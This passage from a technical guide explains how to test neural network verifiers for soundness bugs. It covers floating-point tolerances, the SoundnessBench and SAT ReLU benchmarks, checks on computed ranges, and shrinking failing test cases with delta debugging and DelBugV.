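| Inside the region | Breaks it only if given a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full points | None |
| Inside the region | Doesn't break it even with the tolerance | Penalty | None |
| Outside the region | Irrelevant | Penalty | None |

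The running example shows why the organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs. Suppose the file defines a violation as y ≤ 0.49995. On the exact region, from 0.5 to 1.5, the lowest value of y is 0.5, so "holds" is correct. If the region may stretch by 0.0001, x = 0.4999 becomes an allowed input, y is 0.4999 there, and "violated" is also correct. The tolerance changes the question, so two verifiers can give opposite answers without either making a mistake.

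The effect is larger in a network with many inputs. Suppose a network takes 784 pixels, and raising any one of them slightly changes the output by a tenth of that amount. Widening every pixel's range by 0.0001 can then move the output by nearly 0.008.

The tolerance on outputs leaves a milder form of the problem. In the same example, a verifier could return "violated" with x = 0.5. That input is allowed, and y = 0.5 misses the threshold by only 0.00005, so the verifier gets full points for a wrong verdict. A verifier that correctly returns "holds" also gets full points. This is acceptable in a contest because nobody loses points over the near miss, but a tester shouldn't take the score as evidence that the property is false.

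A fixed tolerance also ignores the scale of the outputs. Multiplying a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its classifications, but it turns a near miss of 0.00005 into one of 0.05, which is penalised under the rule. The reference can also vary, because the organisers run it on the processor of whichever machine type the tool's team chose. They acknowledge that counterexamples extremely close to the boundary may still change class depending on the details of execution.

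### Is the mismatch a bug?

Jia and Rinard treat rounding error as a bug. In their view, a verifier that does not model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively offers no safety guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs or the network. Szász and colleagues likewise judge verifiers against the deployed network, because that is the network people want to be safe.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* expresses the other position, that competition verifiers are supposed to reason about real-valued behaviour. On this view, the tools do not claim to rule out faults caused by rounding. Most developers have in effect chosen this position. Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. The best argument for it is that a proof tied to one order of summation could become invalid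 whenever someone updates a library or changes the graphics card.

But the real-number position doesn't excuse every rounding error. Murray's list covers verifiers that ignore rounding in their own calculations as well as in the network's. If a verifier rounds a bound the wrong way and reports "holds" for a property that is false over the real numbers, that is a bug on either view. If the property is true over the real numbers and only the deployed program violates it, there is a real dispute about whether the verifier has a bug. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers that account for floating-point error should come with stated requirements for the program that runs the network. Stating such requirements would help with other verifiers too, because users could then see what a proof leaves out.

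A tester can usually tell a bug from a rounding error by evaluating the counterexample in exact arithmetic. The stored weights of a ReLU network are fractions, and the network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program that uses fractions can compute the network's exact output. Jia and Rinard checked their images only against PyTorch, so their 82 refutations may include both kinds of error.

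### Sorting counterexamples by distance

How far a counterexample lies past the boundary is a good first guide to the cause of a false "holds", if the tester measures it carefully:

1. Compare the input with the exact limits of the region. The single-precision number nearest to 0.1 is slightly more than 0.1, so an input placed "at" that upper limit may already be outside. If it is, move it inside and run the network again.
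2. Search from there for the deepest violation in the region. If the weight −2 in the running example becomes −3.1, x = 1.4762 gives y = −0.00002, which looks like rounding, but x = 1.5 gives −0.05.
3. Compute the output at that point in exact fractions and in several runtimes. The largest difference from the exact value is an estimate of the rounding error, r.

A fixed cutoff would be a poor substitute for r. Adding 784 products whose sizes total 10 in single precision typically produces an error of about 0.00002, but the worst case is near 0.0005, and cancelling constants like Murray's can make it far larger. With r in hand, the tester can sort the case as follows, where the factor of ten is a rule of thumb:

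| Exact output at the deepest point | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property by more than 10r | Faulty logic | Report a soundness bug |
| Breaks it by less than 10r | Rounding in the verifier | Rerun the verifier in double precision |
| Lies exactly on the threshold and counts as a violation | Rounding, or a parser that confuses ≤ with < | Inspect the parsed specification |
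| Satisfies the property, though a runtime breaks it | Rounding in the deployed network | Report it separately, naming the runtime |

A small distance doesn't rule out a bug, because the property itself may be only just false. With a weight of −3.0001, the lowest value of y is −0.00005, so the violation would be tiny even if the verifier were badly broken. The tester should then run the verifier on a stronger property, such as y > 0.7. A correct verifier with slight rounding errors will not confirm it. The invented verifier that leaves the constant out of its DeepPoly line derives a lower bound of about 0.75 and returns "holds", but x = 1.5 violates the property by 0.70005.

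## Tests whose correct answer is known in advance

Sorting counterexamples by distance works only if someone has found a counterexample, and nobody has found one for the hardest test cases. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the correct answer first and then building a test case to fit it.

### Planting a counterexample

SoundnessBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is a set of classifiers trained to misclassify inputs chosen beforehand. If a verifier reports that such a classifier is robust around one of these inputs, the verifier is wrong, and the tester can know this without running a second verifier or an attack.

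The running example can hold a planted counterexample too. The network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) stays at 0.5 or above for x from 0.5 to 1.5. Three more neurons cut a narrow notch in it:

y′ = y − 610 ReLU(x − 1.399) + 1220 ReLU(x − 1.4) − 610 ReLU(x − 1.401).

Outside the range from 1.399 to 1.401, the new terms cancel, so y′ = y. At x = 1.4, y is 0.6 and the notch is 0.61 deep, so y′ is −0.01 and the property y′ > 0 is false. The property fails in only about one part in 30,000 of the region. A gradient attack moving right from x = 1 follows a gentle slope towards 1.5 and will usually step over the notch if its steps are longer than 0.002.

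But a hand-built notch is a poor test, because a verifier that splits on neurons isolates it after a few splits, and because the notch tests only the code for linear layers and ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues instead train the network to make the mistake, so the same method works for pooling layers or transformers.

Zhou and colleagues generate 20 artificial inputs for each network, each with random values between −1 and 1 and a random label of 0 or 1. For ten of them, they choose a counterexample at random by moving every coordinate up or down by 98% to 100% of the allowed radius. This puts it near a corner of the region, and a region with 25 coordinates has about 34 million corners. They give the other ten inputs no counterexample, so that a developer running the benchmark can't assume every property is false.

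Training has two aims that pull against each other. The network must be wrong at the chosen point x*, and it must be right everywhere an attack is likely to look. For the first aim, the loss at each chosen point is

max(0, f_correct(x*) − f_wrong(x*) + 0.01).

This loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training stops widening the lead. Ordinary cross-entropy loss would keep widening it, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. (Their printed formula takes the correct class's score at the original input instead of at x*, presumably by mistake, since a counterexample compares two scores at the same point.) A lead of 0.01 is 100 times the output tolerance in the 2026 competition, so rounding is unlikely to explain why a verifier misses the counterexample.

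The second aim calls for adversarial training. In every epoch (one pass over the data), an attack searches each region from up to 150 random starting points, and training corrects the network at the perturbation the attack finds. This failed on its own because correcting the network at the newest perturbation often made it fail on older ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the perturbations from the last 300 epochs and average the loss over all of them. They train each network for 5,000 epochs.

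Both devices turned out to be necessary. On networks with one convolutional layer, the average number of counterexamples that stayed hidden, out of ten, was as follows:

| Radius and inputs | No margin loss | Window of 1 or 10 | Window of 100 | Margin loss and window of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 25 inputs | 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2, 75 inputs | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5, 25 inputs | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
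| 0.5, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Training turned all 260 chosen points into real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region much harder, first with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and then with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. Only 206 counterexamples survived these attacks, spread over 26 networks of nine designs. One network with a pooling layer kept none, so it can't be used to catch a verifier that wrongly reports "holds".

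The surviving counterexamples are hard to find because misclassified inputs occupy so little of the input region. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input. The mean was 0.00026 for a pooling network with an input region of radius 0.5, and 0.00073 for a transformer with a radius of 0.2. They used an attack to search for the nearest input, so the true distances may be smaller. A cube extending 0.00026 from its center along each axis would fill about 10^−82 of the pooling network's 25-dimensional input region.

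The counterexamples are hidden only from the attacks used in the filter. Several verifiers found some of the 206 hidden counterexamples through their own searches, and alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 in the 2026 competition's version of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new attack that verifiers adopt.

### The false proofs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per test case. They report percentages for each network, and some of these rest on very few cases (one "100%" is a single property). Multiplying the percentages by the number of hidden counterexamples gives these totals:

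| Verifier | False "holds" | Where |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh and transformers |
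| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou have smaller totals because they could not read the transformers. PyRAT's lack of errors is also weaker evidence of soundness, because it proved nothing on the pooling and Tanh networks, even for the inputs without a planted counterexample.

The pooling errors all came from the bug in auto_LiRPA, which always moved a pooling window by its own width. In an invented example, a window three numbers wide should move one place at a time along a row of six numbers, the first three between 0 and 1 and the last three between 1 and 2. The second output is the mean of the second, third and fourth numbers, so it can be as low as 1/3. Code that moves the window three places averages the fourth, fifth and sixth numbers instead and gets a range of 1 to 2. A verifier using that range would "prove" that the second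 output is always above 0.5.

Splitting a region into smaller pieces can't repair such an error. It tightens bounds that are correct but loose, whereas these bounds are computed for the wrong windows, and splitting only makes them tighter for those same windows.

When both tools split on neurons, they returned "holds" for the same ten false properties. PyRAT could not have contradicted them, because it returned neither a proof nor a counterexample on any pooling network. Marabou found counterexamples on some of those networks, so a wider comparison might have exposed the errors, but we can't tell from the published averages whether those counterexamples were for the same properties.

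The bug also made the two verifiers look more capable. On the inputs without planted counterexamples, each reported proofs for 75% of the properties of the pooling networks when splitting on neurons, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. In an ordinary benchmark, this would have looked like a large lead in performance. Zhou and colleagues now mark those proofs as probably unsound. Marabou's 2023 version shows the same pattern on the transformers, where it reported proofs for 100% of the properties and alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none.

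Zhou and colleagues tested the version of alpha-beta-CROWN entered in the 2024 competition. Three of the seven people behind SoundnessBench had co-written the 2020 paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, so knowing the code well had not been enough to spot the mistake. The team sent its test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the mistake, and both verifiers adopted the correction. In a rerun, alpha-beta-CROWN repeated the false proofs with all five random seeds, although the percentages given for that rerun don't match the counts elsewhere in the paper.

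Nobody has identified the cause of Marabou's errors. The 2023 version returned "holds" for all ten false properties of one network using Tanh, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, and for 19 of 20 on the transformers. It made no such error on a smaller Tanh network. Marabou's developers suspect the tool's connection to Gurobi's quadratic-programming engine. The 2024 version made no errors on Tanh, but because the cause is unknown, the fault may still be present in a form these test cases don't trigger.

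No verifier failed on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the 206 counterexamples. Every false "holds" result involved a pooling layer, Tanh or a transformer. The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition has none of these. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a simple feedforward network and a residual network built from standard operators (linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs and reshaping). More tools can handle these operators, but this version could not have exposed any of the bugs just described. Developers who add support for a new layer would do better to train their own networks containing it. Zhou and colleagues retrained one pooling design and one transformer with new random seeds, and each attempt produced between 4 and 10 hidden counterexamples.

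### Bugs inserted on purpose

A benchmark that finds some bugs may still miss most of them. To measure how many it misses, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into the versions of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT that split the input region, then ran them on four convolutional networks.

One inserted bug shrinks the input region and every intermediate range towards the values at its centre by a fraction α. No false "holds" appeared on any of the four networks until α reached 0.26, and on one network alpha-beta-CROWN gave none until α reached 0.50. The other bug discards a fraction β of the new pieces after every split. The first false "holds" appeared at values of β between 0.38 and 0.45.

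Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that a large bug can go undetected. At α = 0.25, the broken verifier examines less than a thousandth of the volume of a region with 25 inputs. The planted counterexample lies outside that part, since every coordinate of the perturbation is at least 98% of the radius. The test still didn't expose the bug, presumably because the verifier could not finish its proof in 100 seconds, even for the smaller region.

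The thresholds for β suggest the same thing. A verifier using branch and bound reports "holds" when it has no pieces left to examine. If it splits every piece in two and loses a fraction β of the resulting pieces, the number of pieces is multiplied by 2(1 − β) at each step. The number of pieces therefore shrinks only if β is more than 0.5, or somewhat less if the verifier can prove some of them, which fits the observed 0.38 to 0.45. At β = 0.1, the piece containing the counterexample has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 splits, so the verifier has very probably lost it by then, but is still working through the other pieces when time runs out.

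SoundnessBench detects a bug only if the verifier completes the faulty proof within the time limit. A longer limit or a network that is easier to verify would make the benchmark more sensitive.

### Boolean formulas written as networks

SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, consists of 100 networks that each encode a random 3-SAT formula. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Half the formulas in the benchmark are satisfiable. They have between 2 and 100 variables, and between one and five clauses per variable. SAT solvers can easily decide formulas this small, so the correct answers are known in advance.

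The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden layer and two outputs, y1 and y2. A counterexample is an input for which y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Ladner and colleagues give these conditions and the number of neurons but not the weights. The following weights fit the conditions and the number of neurons.

Here 1 means true and 0 means false. The clause "x1 or not x2" fails only if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The neuron ReLU(x2 − x1) detects this failure by outputting 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other three. In general, a clause's neuron computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms and "not x" counts as 1 − x. Adding "or x3" to the clause, for example, gives ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3). The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so if every input is 0 or 1, it equals 1 exactly when no clause fails.

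The second output has to reject fractions. For each variable, the network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on. It is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. (This is the running example's function at half the size in both directions.) The second output adds these terms up, so y2 ≤ 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

For c clauses and v variables, this takes one neuron per clause and two per variable. Ladner and colleagues report this total, c + 2v, which is at most 700 neurons.

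Adding one clause to a formula can reverse the correct verdict, as an example with two variables and shorter clauses shows. The clauses "x1 or not x2", "x1 or x2" and "not x1 or x2" are all true only if both variables are true. The corresponding network has seven hidden neurons, and its only counterexample is the input (1, 1), so the correct verdict is "violated". Adding the clause "not x1 or not x2" adds the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which outputs 1 at that input and lowers y1 to 0. No counterexample remains, so the correct verdict becomes "holds".

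These properties are hard to prove without splitting. If every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to at least 1, so no clause neuron fires and y1 = 1 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Only y2 rules this input out, and linear bounds lose this information. DeepPoly's upper line for ReLU(2x − 1) between 0 and 1 is x, so the lower bound on x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 everywhere. A verifier has to split the region to get a tighter bound, so SAT ReLU is a good test of branching code.

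It also makes a 2026 result suspicious. SuperSimple never splits, yet it got credit for 31 "holds" verdicts on this benchmark. With weights like these, its bounds should have left every such case "unknown". Rounding, or confusion between y2 ≤ 0 and y2 < 0, probably produced the right answers by accident.

Half of SAT ReLU's properties are known to be true, whereas SoundnessBench has only false and undecided ones. SAT ReLU can therefore reveal when a verifier wrongly answers "violated". However, attacks find its counterexamples easily, because the slope of y2 pushes every input away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition found all 50 counterexamples. The satisfiable formulas therefore test a verifier's proof code only if the tester switches the attacks off, as Tsao and Talbot did in their experiment with JET.

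### Comparing real values with computed ranges

ACT's check on sampled inputs, which follows Liu and Sui's *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency* (2026), can catch wrong bounds even when the verdict is right. In the running example, the second hidden neuron, ReLU(x − 1), ranges from 0 to 0.5. Suppose a faulty verifier that uses plain intervals computes a range of 0 to 0.2. It then computes a lower bound on y of 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and correctly reports "holds". The bug makes the verifier look better than it is, because with the right range it would have computed a lower bound of −0.5 and reported "unknown".

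Running the network at x = 1.5 exposes the fault, because the neuron outputs 0.5. Any x above 1.2 exposes it, and these values make up 30% of the region, so ten random samples would all miss the fault only about 3% of the time.

Random samples do far worse with many inputs. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 pixels with weights of equal size, where each pixel can move up or down by the same amount. The sum reaches an end of its range only if every pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that pushes the sum towards that end. In a random sample most of these movements cancel, and the sum typically strays from the centre by only 2% of the distance to either end. Even the most extreme of a million samples would get only about a tenth of the way, so the samples would not reveal a bug that made the verifier compute a range a fifth of its proper width.

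A tester should therefore choose the inputs deliberately. For a neuron in the first layer, moving each pixel as far as allowed, up or down according to the sign of its weight, reaches the exact end of the range. One such run would expose even a slight version of the shrinking bug that SoundnessBench did not detect at α = 0.25. For deeper neurons, an attack can search for the input that pushes the neuron's value furthest outside the computed range. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a related measure when generating new bound rules. If a rule fails a soundness check, a solver supplies counterexamples, and a cost function uses them to measure how far the rule is from being sound.

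The comparison is valid only if the input meets every assumption behind the range. When a verifier examines the case where the second neuron is on, its ranges apply only to x ≥ 1, so a run at x = 0.8 can't test them. Some tools also narrow their ranges to inputs that might break the property. CORA, for example, repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs, so a harmless input may fall outside its ranges even if the tool has no bug.

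Testers who prove a bound rule correct don't have to choose which inputs to sample. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) describes a language for writing such rules and a way to check automatically whether they are sound. Its developers inserted random mistakes into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a plus with a minus, a maximum with a minimum, or an upper bound with a lower one. The check caught an inserted mistake in every operation they tried, usually in less than a second for simple operations. ProveSound, the related tool by Singh and colleagues, returns values that a tester can use to build a network on which the faulty rule fails. Unlike sampled runs, neither tool tests the verifier's own code.

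Sampling would probably have caught the pooling bug without any special training. Setting each of the six numbers in the row to the middle of its range makes the second output 0.83, outside the faulty range of 1 to 2. The method looks less promising for Marabou, because if the fault lies in the exchange with Gurobi, every range computed beforehand could be correct.

### Which faults each test can catch

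The table assumes that a tester switches attacks off for SAT ReLU and runs the original network file when checking ranges.

| Fault in the verifier | SoundnessBench | SAT ReLU | Checking ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bounds for an unusual layer | Yes, if a network contains the layer and the proof finishes | No, it has only linear layers and ReLUs | Yes, if a chosen input leaves the range |
| A piece of the region lost after a split | Only if the proof of the rest finishes | Only if the proof of the rest finishes | No, the remaining ranges are correct |
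| ≤ read as < in the specification | Unlikely, the planted errors are usually past the threshold | Yes, every counterexample lies exactly on it | No |
| Wrong answer from an external solver | Yes | Possibly | Usually not |
| "Violated" for a true property | No | Yes | No |
| Bounds that are needlessly loose | No | Only as extra "unknown" verdicts and timeouts | No, a wide range contains everything |

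Checking that every sampled input belongs to at least one piece would fill one of the gaps. This check resembles the test that Davis and colleagues ran on VERAPAK's partitioning code, but it doesn't require computing volumes, so it also works for images.

A planted counterexample is also the best input for checking ranges. If a verifier returns "holds" for a property that the planted input violates, the tester can run that input through the network and compare the values at each step with the verifier's ranges. The final bound will exclude the network's real output. Working backward from there, the tester will find a range that excludes a real value, a part of the region that the verifier missed, or a file that it misread. With the pooling bug, the first wrong range had to be the one after the pooling layer.

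## Shrinking a failing test case until the fault can be found

Checking a verifier's ranges layer by layer is practical on a small network, but failing test cases are often large. One disagreement in the 2021 competition involved a network with 9,326 neurons. Before checking the ranges, a tester can replace such a case with a much smaller one that still makes the verifier fail.

### Delta debugging

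Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work for ordinary programs and called their method delta debugging. It removes part of the input, runs the program again and keeps the change only if the program still fails. Their algorithm, ddmin, chooses what to remove:

1. Cut the input into two parts of about equal size.
2. Run the program on each part alone. If one part still causes the failure, throw away the rest and start again with that part.
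3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and run the program on what remains. If the failure persists, leave that part out and continue.
4. If nothing works, cut the input into twice as many parts and try again. Stop when each part is a single element and every one of them is needed.

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. The failure might still remain if two elements were removed together, but checking every combination would take up to 2^n − 1 runs for n elements. ddmin needs at most n² + 3n runs, and only about 2 log₂ n if one element alone causes the failure. It cut a C program that crashed the GCC compiler from 755 characters to 77, and a sequence of user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser from 95 to 3.

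Deleting arbitrary parts of an ONNX file usually leaves a file that no verifier can read. A tool that shrinks test cases for verifiers therefore has to make changes that always produce a working network.

### DelBugV's loop

Elsaleh and Katz built DelBugV to shrink failing test cases. Its inputs are a faulty verifier, a reference verifier that gave the right answer, and the test case on which they disagreed. Before using it, the tester determines which verifier is faulty by running the network on the counterexample.

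DelBugV tries a list of network simplifications in order and runs the verifiers on the smaller network after each one. It keeps the change if the faulty verifier returns "violated" with an invalid counterexample, or if one verifier returns "holds" and the other "violated". Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries the next one. After each success, it makes a new list for the smaller network. It stops when no simplification works or time runs out.

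If the original error is an invalid counterexample, DelBugV can run without a reference verifier and keep each change after which the counterexample is still invalid. This mode would have suited Agate, whose output code corrupted its counterexamples in 2026. DelBugV could probably have shrunk those networks to almost nothing, which would have shown the developer that the network had little to do with the error.

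### Three ways to simplify a network

All three simplifications use a counterexample I from one of the verifiers. They keep the network's output at I the same but may change its output on other inputs.

Elsaleh and Katz illustrate them on a network with one input, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output:

a₁ = ReLU(10 − 5x), a₂ = ReLU(−0.5x − 2.5), a₃ = ReLU(7 − x)

b₁ = ReLU(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8), b₂ = ReLU(0.5a₂ + 2), b₃ = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃)

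y = 0.25b₁ + 2b₂ + 0.5b₃

A violation is an x from 5 to 10 for which y is also from 5 to 10. At x = 5, the sums entering the first hidden layer are −15, −5 and 2, so only a₃ is on, with a value of 2. The sums entering the second layer are 4, 2 and −2, so b₁ = 4, b₂ = 2 and b₃ = 0. The output is y = 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, so x = 5 is a violation.

**Fixing ReLUs.** DelBugV replaces each ReLU in a layer with the linear piece it uses at I. A neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and a neuron that is off always outputs 0. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one. If the two layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and constants c₁ and c₂, the merged layer has

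W = W₂DW₁ and c = W₂Dc₁ + c₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on at I and a 0 for each that is off.

In the example, b₁ and b₂ are on and b₃ is off. Merging the last two layers gives the weights 0.25 × (0.8, −1, −2) + 2 × (0, 0.5, 0) = (0.2, 0.75, −0.5) and the constant 0.25 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 6. The new output is

y = 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃ + 6,

which is still 5 at x = 5. The two networks happen to agree everywhere from 5 to 10, but at x = 0 the original outputs 11 and the new one 4.5. Fixing the remaining hidden layer as well leaves y = 0.5x + 2.5, with no ReLUs at all.

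**Unrolling convolutional layers.** A convolutional layer is a linear layer whose matrix is mostly zeros. For example, sliding the weights (p, q) along three numbers gives two sums, so the matrix has two rows, (p, q, 0) and (0, p, q). DelBugV writes out the layer's full matrix, repeats each filter's constant at every position, and then fixes the ReLUs and merges the layer as before. The merged layer can have many more connections than the two it replaces, but later steps can shrink it.

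Unrolling also bypasses the verifier's code for convolution. If the bug is in that code, the failure disappears and DelBugV has to restore the convolutional layer. None of the three simplifications makes a convolutional layer smaller while keeping it convolutional, so the developer would be left with a large layer.

**Merging two neurons.** If two neurons in a layer are both on or both off at I, DelBugV replaces them with one neuron whose incoming weights and constant are the averages of theirs. If their values at I are v₁ and v₂, and their weights into some neuron in the next layer are w₁ and w₂, the merged neuron's weight is

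2(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / (v₁ + v₂).

The merged neuron's value at I is the average of v₁ and v₂, so multiplying it by this weight gives w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, exactly what the two neurons contributed before. If one neuron is on and the other is off, DelBugV simply deletes the one that is off. (The printed formula takes v₁ and v₂ from the next layer, but the worked example correctly uses the values of the neurons being merged.)

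Merging b₁ and b₂ in the original example gives the neuron ReLU(0.4a₁ − 0.25a₂ − a₃ + 5), which equals 3 at x = 5. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is 2(0.25 × 4 + 2 × 2)/6 = 5/3, so the network's output at x = 5 is still 5. At x = 7, however, the merged network outputs 8.33 instead of the original 6.

The verifier that omits the constant from its DeepPoly line shows how the acceptance test stops DelBugV from simplifying away the error. On y = ReLU(x) − 3.1 ReLU(x − 1), with x from 0.5 to 1.5, the verifier returns "holds" although y is −0.05 at x = 1.5. Fixing both ReLUs in their states at that point gives y = 3.1 − 2.1x. The property is still false, but the verifier now answers correctly because the network has no ReLU left, so DelBugV undoes the change. Merging the two neurons gives y = −0.05 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the verifier is again correct because the merged neuron never switches off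 in the region. DelBugV therefore leaves the network unchanged, which shows the developer that the error needs a neuron that can be either on or off.

### How far the networks shrank

Elsaleh and Katz ran DelBugV on 13 disagreements from VNN-COMP 2021 among Marabou, nnenum, NNV and NeuralVerification.jl. The layer counts in this table include the input and output layers:

| Network | Cases | Neurons before | Neurons after | Layers before | Layers after |
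|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 310 | 6 or 7 | 8 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 4 | 310 | 9 or 10 | 8 | 3 or 4 |
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 310 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 310 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| MNIST | 1 | 1,306 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convolutional, colour images | 1 | 9,326 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The reported average reduction is 96.8%, though the reported neuron counts give 97.6%. Fixing ReLUs in fully connected layers accounted for 66% of the reduction.

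The two-layer results are the most informative. A network with only an input and an output layer computes a linear formula, but in six cases the faulty verifier still failed on one. Those failures can't come from approximating ReLUs or splitting on them, so the parser, the code that handles specifications, the counterexample output and numerical tolerances are more likely places to look. The case that kept all eight layers probably does depend on ReLUs. Elsaleh and Katz don't draw these conclusions, and they don't report what caused any of the 13 failures or which verifier was at fault in each. The experiment shows that DelBugV makes failing cases small, but it doesn't show that this helped a developer find a bug faster.

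Some of the neuron totals are also puzzling. Fixing every ReLU in an ACAS Xu network leaves five inputs and five outputs, or 10 neurons, but five cases ended with only 6 or 7. The 11 neurons left in the MNIST network can't include its 784 inputs. DelBugV presumably merged inputs too, which would have required changing the specification to match, but Elsaleh and Katz don't explain how.

The order of the steps affects the running time more than the final size of the network. In a separate test on five disagreements, Elsaleh and Katz used only neuron merging and compared five ways of choosing pairs. Every order shrank the networks by about 96%, but an arbitrary order succeeded in only 37.2% of its attempts. The success rate was 75.9% when they first merged pairs that were inactive at the counterexample, then active pairs, and preferred neurons with similar values within each group. Going from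 310 neurons to 12 takes 298 successful merges, so the better order needs roughly 390 attempts instead of 800, and each attempt may require running two verifiers.

Fixing ReLUs from the output backward worked slightly better than fixing them from the input forward. In one case, the backward order removed 96.7% of the neurons in 9 attempts, while the forward order removed 80.6% in 12. On the one convolutional network in this comparison, only the forward order removed any neurons, so DelBugV handles convolutional layers before the others.

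### When the error changes along the way

Elsaleh and Katz recognise that, during shrinking, the faulty verifier may start giving the right answer just as the reference verifier starts giving a wrong one. The two answers still differ, so DelBugV keeps the change, and the developer of the faulty verifier receives a test case that the verifier handles correctly.

They consider this unlikely because each step changes the network only locally. But a run can include hundreds of steps, and if each had a 0.1% chance of causing a flip, 298 steps would have a 26% chance of causing at least one. To reduce this risk, they use several reference verifiers and require them all to return the same answer while the faulty one returns a different answer. This makes a flip much less likely, provided the reference verifiers don't share the code that fails.

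When the original error is a false "holds", the tester has a simpler way to rule out a flip. All three simplifications preserve the output at the input I, so if I violated the property on the original network, it also does so on every smaller one, apart from rounding. The tester can run each smaller network on I and keep the change only if I still violates the property and the faulty verifier still returns "holds". This check needs a reference verifier only to find I, and doesn't need one at all if I is a planted counterexample from SoundnessBench. Elsaleh and Katz, by contrast, write that a false "holds" always requires a reference verifier.

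The faulty verifier may also start failing for a different reason as the network shrinks. DelBugV's conditions accept any wrong behaviour, so a false "holds" on the original network can turn into an invalid counterexample on the smaller one. Requiring the same wrong verdict at every step prevents this, but two bugs can produce the same verdict. After fixing the bug that the small case exposed, the developer should rerun the original case. If it still fails, the small case exposed a different bug, and the tester can start shrinking again.

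### Shrinking the specification

DelBugV shrinks the network but leaves the specification unchanged. Elsaleh and Katz reason that specifications are usually simple already, while network size strongly affects how long verifiers take. That is reasonable for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but less convincing for an MNIST specification with 1,568 input limits, or when the bug is in the code that handles specifications.

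Troxell and colleagues traced the bug in a verifier's handling of "or" to a step that calls an optimisation solver before the main search. The solver checked each way of violating the property in turn, but the step returned only the result of the last check. If an earlier violation was possible and the last was not, the verifier wrongly returned "holds".

Shrinking the network would leave all the alternatives in the file, nine of them for a ten-class robustness property. Removing alternatives instead would reduce them to two, a possible one followed by an impossible one. The error would disappear if either were removed or if the two were swapped, which points almost directly to the faulty code. The tester must keep an alternative that the counterexample satisfies, because otherwise the property may become true, making "holds" the correct answer.

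Narrowing the input region can also help, as long as the counterexample stays inside it. In the example with the weight −3.1, a tester can raise the lower limit on x from 0.5 to about 0.98 before the false "holds" disappears. The second neuron is then on for almost every input in the region, which gives the developer another reason to inspect the code that handles neurons that can switch on or off.

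### Later shrinking tools

No other shrinking tool made for neural network verifiers seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. Other formats have their own shrinking tools, such as C-Reduce for C programs and ddSMT for SMT formulas, but *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) notes that building one takes time and expertise in the format.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a tool called GReduce in *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction*. It records the steps by which a generator produced a failing input, removes some of them and runs the generator again, so the result is usually valid. On deep learning models, GReduce took 0.6% as long as Perses, which shrinks inputs according to their grammar, and its results were about a third of the size.

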